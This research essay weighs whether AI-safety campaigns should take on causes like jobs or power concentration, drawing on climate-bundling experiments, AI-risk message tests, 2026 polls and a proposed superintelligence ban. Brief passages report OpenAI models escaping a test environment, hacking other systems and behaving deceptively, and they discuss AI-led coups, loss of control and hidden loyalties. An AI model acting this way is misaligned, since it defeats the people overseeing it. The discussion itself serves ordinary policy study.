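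Respondents expected the combinations to cut emissions more, but also to interfere more with their lives. As packages became more complex, respondents sometimes paid special attention to the most obvious costs, which is roughly consistent with negativity bias. But complexity did not reverse their preferences, and Fesenfeld concluded that policymakers can raise support for ambitious policies by combining unwanted measures with wanted ones. All the measures served the same goal, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding an unrelated cause.

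Even people who approve of a package may prefer just one part of it. *Examining public support for comprehensive policy packages to tackle unhealthy food environments* reports an experiment in which an average of 65.4% of respondents supported the packages. When respondents could choose a single measure from the package instead, they did so in 46.6% of the tasks, and about a third did so nearly every time. Resistance decreased when people could design their own package, which suggests that some objected to the particular combination rather than to combining measures.

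In May 2020, Bergquist and colleagues asked 1,049 Americans about adding climate measures to coronavirus relief. *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages*, published by Equitable Growth, reports that investment in wind and solar power raised support for a relief package by 8.5 points and clean transport raised it by 6.1, while new electricity transmission made no difference. But when asked directly whether Congress should address climate change and the pandemic together, 58% wanted it to focus on coronavirus relief alone.

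The researchers suggest that people feared money for the climate would leave less for the unemployed. This is the public's version of the dilution objection. In the experiment, a package could include wind power without losing anything else, but a real legislature has limited money and time, so people who like every item in a package can still reasonably worry about what will happen to the first one.

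### Arguments about race and class

Advocates can also link a policy to another cause by changing only their arguments for it. Micah English and Joshua Kalla, political scientists at Yale, tested such arguments in 2021. Democrats had begun to emphasise how universal programmes would help racial minorities, although many earlier studies had found that this lowered support. According to History News Network's *Does Racial Justice Depend on Avoiding White Backlash?*, English and Kalla wanted to know whether the Black Lives Matter movement had changed that.

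One survey experiment used six progressive policies, including the Green New Deal, a $15 minimum wage, Medicare for All and the cancellation of $50,000 in student debt. Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism* lists all six. Some respondents read an argument about economic class, some read one about race, and some read one about both. A comparison group read a neutral version.

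The class argument raised support marginally, by 0.09 points on the survey's scale. Commentators disagree about the arguments that mentioned race. Slow Boring calls them mildly counterproductive, and *Yale Prof*, from the conservative outlet Campus Reform, quotes English and Kalla themselves as writing that racial framing "decreases support for race-neutral progressive policies". The Editorial Board (2021) replies that neither of these arguments lowered support in the sample as a whole. These commentators may be describing the same small negative estimates, which some treat as a loss and others as indistinguishable from zero.

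The results are clearer by party. The Editorial Board reports that the combined race and class argument raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, which widened the gap between the parties even though the policy's wording was the same. The class argument raised support among Democrats and had no detectable effect on Republicans. No argument significantly changed support among independents.

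Black respondents found the racial arguments more convincing than white or Hispanic respondents did, but they found the class arguments even more convincing. This weakens one defence of racial framing, that it loses some white support but makes Black voters more enthusiastic. Racial framing could still affect activists, and one told Slow Boring's author that it helps to build enthusiasm among other activists.

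The finding applies to policies that are not obviously about race. In an experiment with 2,320 randomly sampled voters in Los Angeles County, the most effective messages for policies to reduce imprisonment discussed both race and class. Los Angeles is more liberal and more diverse than the country as a whole, and race is clearly relevant to prisons. How a message explains racial inequality may matter as well as the policy's subject. *Framing Intergroup Inequality as Structural Improves White American Support for Equity-Enhancing Policy* reports that messages giving the structural causes of racial inequality increased support among white Americans.

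### An unwelcome opinion from the same speaker

A movement's positions on other issues can affect how people judge its main argument, even if it never combines those issues in one bill. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi 2024) tested this on subjects other than climate, in experiments with about 6,500 American adults. In the main experiment, respondents first gave their views on abortion. Later they read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, either alone or with a statement on abortion from the same source.

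When the source favoured the trade agreement but disagreed with the respondent about abortion, support for the agreement was 12.8 points lower than when the source discussed only trade, and 10.9 points lower than among people who had read nothing. When the source opposed the agreement, disagreement about abortion reduced the argument's effect by about 20 points. Agreement about abortion did not significantly increase the effect in either case. The paper's updated version from April 2026 also reports a second experiment, in which endorsing a ban on adoption by transgender people lowered support for a tax reform by 8 points among opponents of the ban and did not raise it among supporters of the ban.

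Party cues do not seem to explain this. The effect persisted among independents. It also appeared in a follow-up that described the speaker as non-partisan, where pro-choice respondents moved 11.3 points away from the trade agreement after a pro-life statement. A statement about abortion alone did not change people's views on trade, so reminding them of the issue was not enough to produce the effect.

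Trust alone does not explain the results well. Suppose a respondent assumes that half of all speakers share their view on abortion, and is 60% confident in a trade argument from a speaker whose view they don't know. If learning that the speaker disagrees lowers their confidence to 47%, learning that the speaker agrees should raise it to 73%, because the two must average 60%. In the experiment, disagreement lowered confidence by 12.8 points, but agreement raised it by only 2.4. Trust alone could produce both changes only if respondents assumed that about five in six speakers agreed with them. Bonomi thinks it more likely that moral disagreement makes people distance themselves from a speaker they now see as belonging to another group.

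The loss disappeared when respondents believed that the same two statements came from different speakers. If this holds outside the experiment, it is a strong argument for coalitions over multi-issue organisations. When the Sierra Club endorsed reproductive health care in 2022, it gave opponents of abortion a reason to discount what it said about forests. In the nuclear freeze campaign, by contrast, Catholic bishops and secular activists could argue for the same treaty without having to defend each other's views on abortion. A coalition might lose this advantage if it issued a long joint statement, because readers could attribute all of it to one source.

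Abortion is an extreme case, and few people had firm opinions about the trade agreement. The effect was also mainly one-way, since adding an economic argument did little to change people's moral views. A climate group that takes a position on road repairs faces a much smaller risk than these figures suggest.

### What survey answers leave out

Most of these experiments include no arguments against the proposal. *Memo*, from the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, describes a survey that did include them and also varied the stated cost of eleven parts of the Green New Deal. When the question left out how the government would pay, eight of the eleven had more supporters than opponents. The number fell to five with a low stated cost and to four with a high one. A bundle that gains 12 points when it appears to be free could easily lose them once opponents bring up its cost.

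The cost of a climate policy can reduce support by more than bundling increases it. In survey experiments in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) found that raising the cost of a climate agreement from 1% to 2% of national income cut support by 20 points. Benegal and Green observe in *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal* that opponents frequently object to climate policy because of its cost.

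National samples also include few people from coal and oil communities, whose opinions matter most in judging whether retraining and job guarantees can win over the workers they are meant for. A Democrat in Boston may support these policies because they seem fair to miners, even if miners themselves do not support them.

Legislators have reasons other than public opinion to bundle policies. Marshall and colleagues caution against reading their results as advice never to bundle, and point out that sponsors may add provisions to win particular votes in Congress, as they did with Joe Manchin in 2022. A provision that lowers public approval by a few points can be worth including if it wins the fiftieth vote in the Senate.

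The largest gap is that these experiments measured approval, which takes no effort or money, and not participation. They therefore cannot show whether a bundle that reduces support among voters also attracts activists. Researchers could test this by inviting respondents to donate part of their survey payment or sign up for a local event, and then recording who attended.

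## Experiments and polls on which AI risks move the public

Climate researchers have tested many combinations of policies, but researchers who study AI messages have mostly compared one risk with another, so they know more about which dangers worry people than about how people respond when a campaign raises several together.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Some critics of AI safety argue that warnings of extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

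In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, as the table shows. Its last column gives the probability of seeing such a change by chance, adjusted for the 69 preregistered hypotheses.

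| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
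| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the first is clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that supports the critics, and it just misses the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Its estimate was +0.11, with a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a loss as large as 0.42 is unlikely but a small one is possible.

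*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the study, concludes that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. This goes further than the data, because participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, which does not rule out distraction where time and money are limited. Gilardi drew a more modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that public debate should not treat present and future risks as an either-or choice.

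### The reverse test

AI safety groups considering a wider agenda have more reason to worry, as Leicht does, about the opposite effect, in which concern about other harms crowds out concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's article does not test for this effect.

Their experiments included the groups needed for a simple reverse test, which would compare existential-risk ratings in the group that read about immediate harms with those in the control group. The data are public, so the test would not require a new survey.

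Such a comparison would still not quite match what a broadening movement does. A movement usually keeps its original warning and adds others, but participants who read about immediate harms saw no extinction headlines. A closer test would show one group five stories about loss of control, and another group the same five stories plus five about jobs and children. Researchers could then give each participant a dollar to divide among charities that work on these problems. If the second group gave less to work on loss of control, the added causes would have diluted support for it, even if that group said it was as worried about extinction as the first.

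### Eighteen messages in competition

Worry does not always lead to action, so Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey, run in October 2025, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

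Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children were also highly effective. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

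Messages about weapons did well, and they appealed particularly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Preventing AI-assisted mass killing is part of even the narrow AI safety agenda, so a safety group could choose a more persuasive subject without broadening its scope.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to rank messages against each other. Some theme would have ranked first and another last whether all 18 messages had inspired people to act or none had. The survey had no comparison group that read no messages, so there was no baseline for judging whether the messages about extinction or jobs moved anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues also did not record whether respondents later signed or wrote anything.

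Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. One mental-health message, in which a user describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. The result for jobs is uncertain for a different reason, which is that people in focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

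The authors have a stake in the conclusion that public campaigns can work, because organisations that plan campaigns benefit if funders believe the right message will mobilise the public. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risks. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The article recommends two audiences that Seismic identified in its own polling. The authors have less reason to favour jobs over extinction as a theme, and they also want governments to reduce catastrophic risks.

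Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction does badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

This explanation fits the nuclear freeze poorly, since the freeze drew huge crowds against a threat of mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was easier to imagine because people had seen Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities. That accounts for the difference in familiarity, but not for why an aversion to thinking about death failed to keep people away from the freeze.

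### Social Change Lab's mobilisation index

In March 2026 Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The group planned to measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the other scores relative to the highest one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

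Very different results could produce the same scores. Suppose that the petition is the only measure and that zero on the index represents people who read about no harm. If 24% of that group sign, compared with 29% of those who read about environmental harm and 24.7% of those who read about extinction, environmental harm scores 100 and extinction scores 14. The scores are the same if the three figures are 15%, 40% and 18.5%. The extinction message would be slightly weaker than the environmental one in the first case and much weaker in the second.

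Small differences would also be hard to detect. If the final trial kept the eight groups planned in the proposal, each had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

A low rank means that reading about extinction produced less willingness to act than reading about the other harms. It does not show that people dismiss the danger, or that mentioning it would weaken a message about the environment. The petition also does not show what the signatories wanted from regulation, since someone angry about data centres might sign it without caring whether companies limit the training of dangerous models.

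The harm that worries people most may also differ from the one they will act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab's research found AI-enabled warfare causes the most concern. The network infers that warfare is the most likely to set off protests, but environmental harm topped the index of willingness to act.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. The group had expected anger to matter, and had put it first among five ingredients of a successful movement in its 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence. But the finding is a correlation, and people who are already politically active may be both angrier and more willing to sign.

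Extinction came last in both the American and British studies, even though they used different methods. Jobs won in the United States but came well behind environmental harm in Britain. One reason may be that Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages in the American study.

### A disputed fall in concern

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%). When Seismic asked people to rank important problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

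Some advocates also credit Seismic with finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues at Seismic cite the 2025 survey and a 2023 British government survey to show that concern was holding steady at around 60%. The reported fall may come from comparing questions with different wording or samples from different countries. Unless the questions match, it is poor evidence that extinction warnings have put people off.

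### The warning of September 2026

Both ranking studies predate an extinction warning that reached a far larger audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI had received 6.1 million views in 2024, and one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic had received about 1 million in its first 48 hours in February 2026.

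Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems under control, publicly estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Extinction had attracted attention from both parties without a mass campaign about jobs or children.

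Lichtenberg thinks the backlash against data centres may have prepared the public for warnings about extinction from AI. Several polling organisations found that public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. If people who distrusted AI companies because of their electricity bills were more willing to believe a warning about extinction, this would support the gateway argument.

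But the timing also fits other explanations. In July, after reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support ways of pacing development. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's post may have spread partly because it was already spreading. View counts measure attention, but they don't show how many readers changed their minds or joined anything.

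### What the national polls show

Many Americans already feared extinction from AI before Coxon resigned. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to become too advanced for humans to control. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports these figures and notes that 85% of chatbot users in the same survey found the tools helpful, so the fear evidently did not change what people did.

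A week after the resignation, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a higher figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

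These figures do not show a rise from 53% to 73% in a year, because the later questions were easier to say yes to. Someone can be concerned about a threat, or see a moderate risk, without thinking the outcome likely. Answers to separate questions also don't show which risk worries people more. In March, 70% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll thought that AI would cut jobs, but pollsters did not ask them to choose between jobs and survival.

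Support for some restraint is broad and predates the warning. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. In May and June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents agreed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

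People are less united on stopping development. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the subject, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results may be compatible, since people can see a pause that ends with proof of safety as more of a delay than a ban.

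### A new divide over extinction

Concern about extinction has become more partisan, even though support for slowing AI has not split the parties much. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By about September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Almost all of the change came from liberals, and conservatives did not become noticeably less concerned, so the gap between the two groups grew even as the movement gained potential supporters. In the climate experiment, by contrast, social justice measures lowered conservatives' support. The wider gap could still hurt the movement later if conservatives begin to see worry about extinction as a sign of being liberal.

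The poll does not show why liberals changed. Campaigns about data centres, jobs and corporate power may have made them more suspicious of AI in general, or they may have reacted to the Trump administration's support for the industry. Either way, a message about extinction alone is no longer politically neutral, even though it contains no liberal policies.

### Messages that join several risks

None of these experiments randomly assigns people to see a safety message with or without a mention of power concentration, or compares support for one AI safety policy with support for a bundle of policies. The nearest evidence comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August with separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened.

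The message began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and other present problems. It then turned to catastrophic misuse, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. It ended with six policies, including government tests of AI systems, incident reports, a "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports. Engagious concluded that this sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies.

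In the first round, the message supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped a test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Respondents then found future dangers much more plausible, and many were horrified.

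That suggests extinction may have ranked low in the earlier studies as much because people were given no concrete example as because of the subject itself. But the two rounds used different scripts at different times, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to a version, so other changes could have contributed.

The dial tests also cannot show what the added concerns contributed, because everyone heard about present harms, catastrophe and the threat of control by other people in the same message. Respondents in the first round supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so some of the message may have been unnecessary. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", so it is important to test the policies separately.

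Polls offer only indirect evidence on power concentration. Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, but that worry covers criminals as well as governments and companies. King's College London research found that the British public feared AI would mostly benefit investors and large companies (Compare the Cloud, *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*). Fear of unequal profits is very different from fear of a small group ruling everyone else, and inequality messages did poorly in the American ranking study.

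Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to see a safety message alone, with a warning about power concentration, or with a warning about jobs. Each group would then rate the same policy for preventing loss of control and have a chance to sign a petition for it. If about 60% supported the policy to begin with, the researchers would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to detect a 5-point change reliably. To find out whether conservatives reacted differently, they would need about that many conservatives in each group.

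## Which precedents fit the choice facing AI safety

Without experiments on messages about power concentration, people who disagree about the field's scope argue mostly from the history of other movements.

### The precedents each side relies on

Leicht's main comparison is the Leave campaign in Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union. Leave voters had many reasons, but one ambitious demand united them. Leicht infers from the poor results of the anti-EU party UKIP in the following years that their support did not carry over to other goals. However, UKIP's decline may show only that its voters had got what they wanted.

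In 2025, when Leicht was writing, safety groups mostly wanted transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and he thought these demands were too small to rally anyone. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every area, is at least as ambitious as leaving the EU, so this part of his objection has weakened. He also argues that people who join a movement for one demand tend to feel betrayed when that demand changes, which is still a problem if safety policy has to change often.

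He also cites research on environmental protest suggesting that radical groups can help moderate ones as long as people can tell them apart. He doubts they can in AI safety, where campaigners and policy experts may share funders and few outsiders know the field. In April 2026 police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Transformer notes that the suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat, and that PauseAI unequivocally condemned the attack. But PauseAI campaigns on a narrow demand, so a movement can risk being confused with radicals even if it doesn't broaden its agenda.

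*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* uses the precedent of climate change to recommend that safety organisations take no position on "hobby politics", which it distinguishes from politics the field cannot avoid, such as treaties and rules on computing power. The precedent supports this advice only weakly, because Americans had divided over climate long before the Green New Deal. The author concedes that opponents will try to polarise an issue whatever its advocates do, so silence on other causes offers at most partial protection. A commenter adds that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, split almost evenly on climate action, so the American pattern is not inevitable.

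Another commenter objects that avoiding the left has also done harm, because safety-minded people who were wary of left-wing politics went to work for AI companies and ended up helping them race.

Advocates of a wide coalition draw a more hopeful lesson from climate activism, which grew from a small circle of worried scientists into a global cause. Transformer also quotes John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. He wants safety advocates to "take side roads" through people's worries about their children or a nearby data centre. Alex McCoy of Humans First calls such worries the "symptoms" and sees the underlying problem as a group of unaccountable investors and executives who are gathering enormous power.

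McCoy's argument resembles that of environmental justice groups, which said in 1990 that pollution was part of a wider struggle over who holds power. It differs from the gateway argument because someone who thinks all the harms have one root does not regard jobs or surveillance as a detour.

Others say that safety research already covers many subjects, and the breadth of the International AI Safety Report supports them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the research has a single subject to protect, but it does not address Leicht's worry about what a mass movement would demand.

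### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Seven of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* concern human control. They include off-switches for powerful systems and a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Others cover labels for AI-generated content, privacy, family bonds and the legal liability of AI companies. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, which makes the declaration easy to sign but leaves it unclear which principles a given signatory would fight for.

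The theme of avoiding concentration of power has six principles. Several concern ordinary economic power, such as monopolies, bailouts and the sharing of prosperity. The principle against irreversibly limiting humanity's future options comes closest to the danger that 80,000 Hours describes, but none of the six mentions a coup or replacing soldiers with obedient machines. A trade unionist and a safety researcher could therefore both endorse this theme with different dangers in mind, as in the conflationary alliances that Critch describes.

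The declaration has attracted an unusual range of partners. Hardin lists Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the declaration, was spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states.

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the programme included religious leaders, film actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Days earlier, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said that companies, rather than Congress, should police safety.

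After the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) claimed on the institute's behalf, in *The pro-human movement is winning*, that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He named no candidates and gave no figures, and the voters may have had other reasons for their choice. So far the declaration has brought publicity and allies, but any effect on legislation is hard to find.

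### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released their bill eight days after the assembly. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

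The Act is broad in a different way from the Green New Deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, lists no measures on jobs, children or electricity bills, which would have made the Act a bundle of policies. The sponsors instead defined the danger widely, counting as superintelligence any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Because this definition depends on what a system can do, it covers a system that a coup plotter directs as well as one that acts by itself. A bill can therefore address the most extreme kind of power concentration without adding a second policy.

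The Act would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that one of these traits is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say existing models have. If so, the ban would cover the leading companies' current systems. Casar could still be right that the bill would not pause all AI, as he told reporters, but a legislator who wants only to prevent future superintelligence may not want to outlaw products already in use.

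*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, says that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren had backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly, before the full text was public. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Alliance shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence, so the bill lost its endorsement because of the severity of the remedy rather than any added cause.

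In November Casar told an interviewer that he wanted the next Congress to consider a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought such a bill might win Republican support. The full Act has not become law, and its main achievement so far may be to have given Casar a starting point for this narrower bill.

### Five questions about a proposed addition

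The precedents suggest five questions to ask before a movement adds a cause. The last concerns the points where partners disagree.

| Question | Precedent behind it |
|---|---|
| Is the addition part of the same causal problem? | European voters favoured climate packages that protected the people who would bear the costs |
| Does it carry a partisan cue? | The name "Green New Deal" came to lower support by itself |
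| Which kind of support does the movement need? | The freeze won referendums, but only governments could halt weapons production |
| Can all partners share one demand? | Unions, churches and peace groups all endorsed the same two-sided freeze |
| Can opponents exploit the seams? | Reagan's aides hoped that abortion would divide the freeze's religious supporters |

How much each answer matters depends on what the movement wants to do, so the answers do not add up to a score. For example, a partisan cue matters a great deal to a campaign for a federal law but very little to a research institute choosing what to study.

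### Power concentration

Extreme power concentration and loss of control have a common cause, which is AI that can replace the people whose cooperation rulers now need. AI that could carry out a coup for a president could also carry one out for itself if it obeyed nobody. Extreme power concentration can also lead to loss of control, since a leader whom nobody can overrule can skip safety tests. Some measures would help against both, such as letting outside inspectors see how companies use their most capable systems internally.

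But a measure that reduces one risk can increase another, even when both risks have the same cause. More obedient AI reduces the risk of loss of control but makes a coup easier. Requiring one government department to approve all advanced AI might slow a dangerous race, but it would give great power to whoever runs the department. The Act would give that power to a cabinet department, which would normally answer to the president. Researchers who considered only loss of control could recommend either measure without considering who would gain power from it.

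This is a strong reason to include extreme power concentration in the field's research, whether or not doing so recruits anyone. Environmental justice is the closest precedent. Its researchers asked who lived near toxic waste and found a problem that conservation groups had missed by asking only how much waste there was.

McCoy's claim about a single root is broader than this argument supports. Unaccountable executives may be one reason companies keep building dangerous systems, but governments compete too. Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and he could make the same objection if the companies had different owners or paid higher taxes. Reducing inequality may be worthwhile, but it would not necessarily make AI easier to control.

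Whether a warning about concentrated power sounds partisan depends heavily on the wording. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presented the Act as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". Bannon, on the right, told the assembly that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Hostility to rich technology executives evidently appeals to some people on both sides.

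Other versions are more clearly left-wing. Ekō, a campaign group that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, runs a public petition for it that attacks "billionaires like Musk and Altman" and mentions rising healthcare bills, which appear nowhere in the declaration's 33 principles. A conservative who accepts the principles might still refuse to sign the petition.

Warnings about coups have a different problem, because listeners are likely to think of the current president. Republicans may hear an attack on Donald Trump, and Democrats may hear one on the next Democratic president. Campaigners could try describing a danger from any government, but nobody has tested whether this would reassure people. Liberals are also already more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, so campaigners would not be starting with a politically neutral issue.

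The answer also depends on the kind of support a movement needs. Experts can study hidden loyalties in AI systems without majority approval. A federal law usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which in most years means votes from both parties, so a message that excites the left and repels the right would do more harm than good. Enthusiasm matters more for a protest. McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and uses concentrated power to explain what connects them. The American message tests fit this approach, since messages about jobs did well and messages about inequality did poorly.

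Partners who fear concentrated power may still want different laws. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that speakers at the assembly largely agreed on the need for safeguards but disagreed about what these should be. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology before turning to regulation at home. A commenter on the asteroid essay had predicted such a split between nationalists and internationalists rather than left and right.

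Sanders and Bannon may still share some demands. The summary of the Act mentions export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad, and Bannon wants to stop China from obtaining American chips. Both could support tighter controls, but they would probably disagree later if Sanders offered to relax them in return for a treaty.

Casar's skinny bill would make a better shared demand. One principle in the declaration says that designers must not build AI systems able to "autonomously self-improve", so its signatories have already accepted the idea in spirit. Many kinds of organisation would then support one demand, as they did in the nuclear freeze. The drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, and Reason points out that the full Act never does. AI already contributes to the research that improves it, so a strict definition would stop current work, while a loose one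 might stop nothing. If legislators left the definition vague, they could weaken the demand as Congress weakened the freeze.

Opponents of power concentration have no equally simple demand. Some partners would welcome breaking up AI companies and others would welcome a powerful federal regulator, but many conservatives would see the regulator as another concentration of power. A narrower option is a ban on AI systems that secretly serve one person or faction. The declaration's statement that AI must be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests" comes close to this. Supporters of such a ban would not have to agree about billionaires, though inspectors would need a reliable way to detect hidden loyalties.

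Opponents already have issues they could use to divide a wide coalition. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. If Republican leaders called a vote on a treaty with Beijing, as Mitch McConnell did with the Green New Deal, the coalition's nationalists and internationalists would have to take opposite sides in public. Opponents could also use the movement's own argument against the proposed department. A joint declaration makes it easier for them to direct both attacks at every signatory.

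The freeze suggests that AI safety could limit this risk by having researchers study power concentration under their own names while a separate campaign asks for one measure that all its partners understand the same way. The precedents give much less support to a safety organisation campaigning against billionaires in general.
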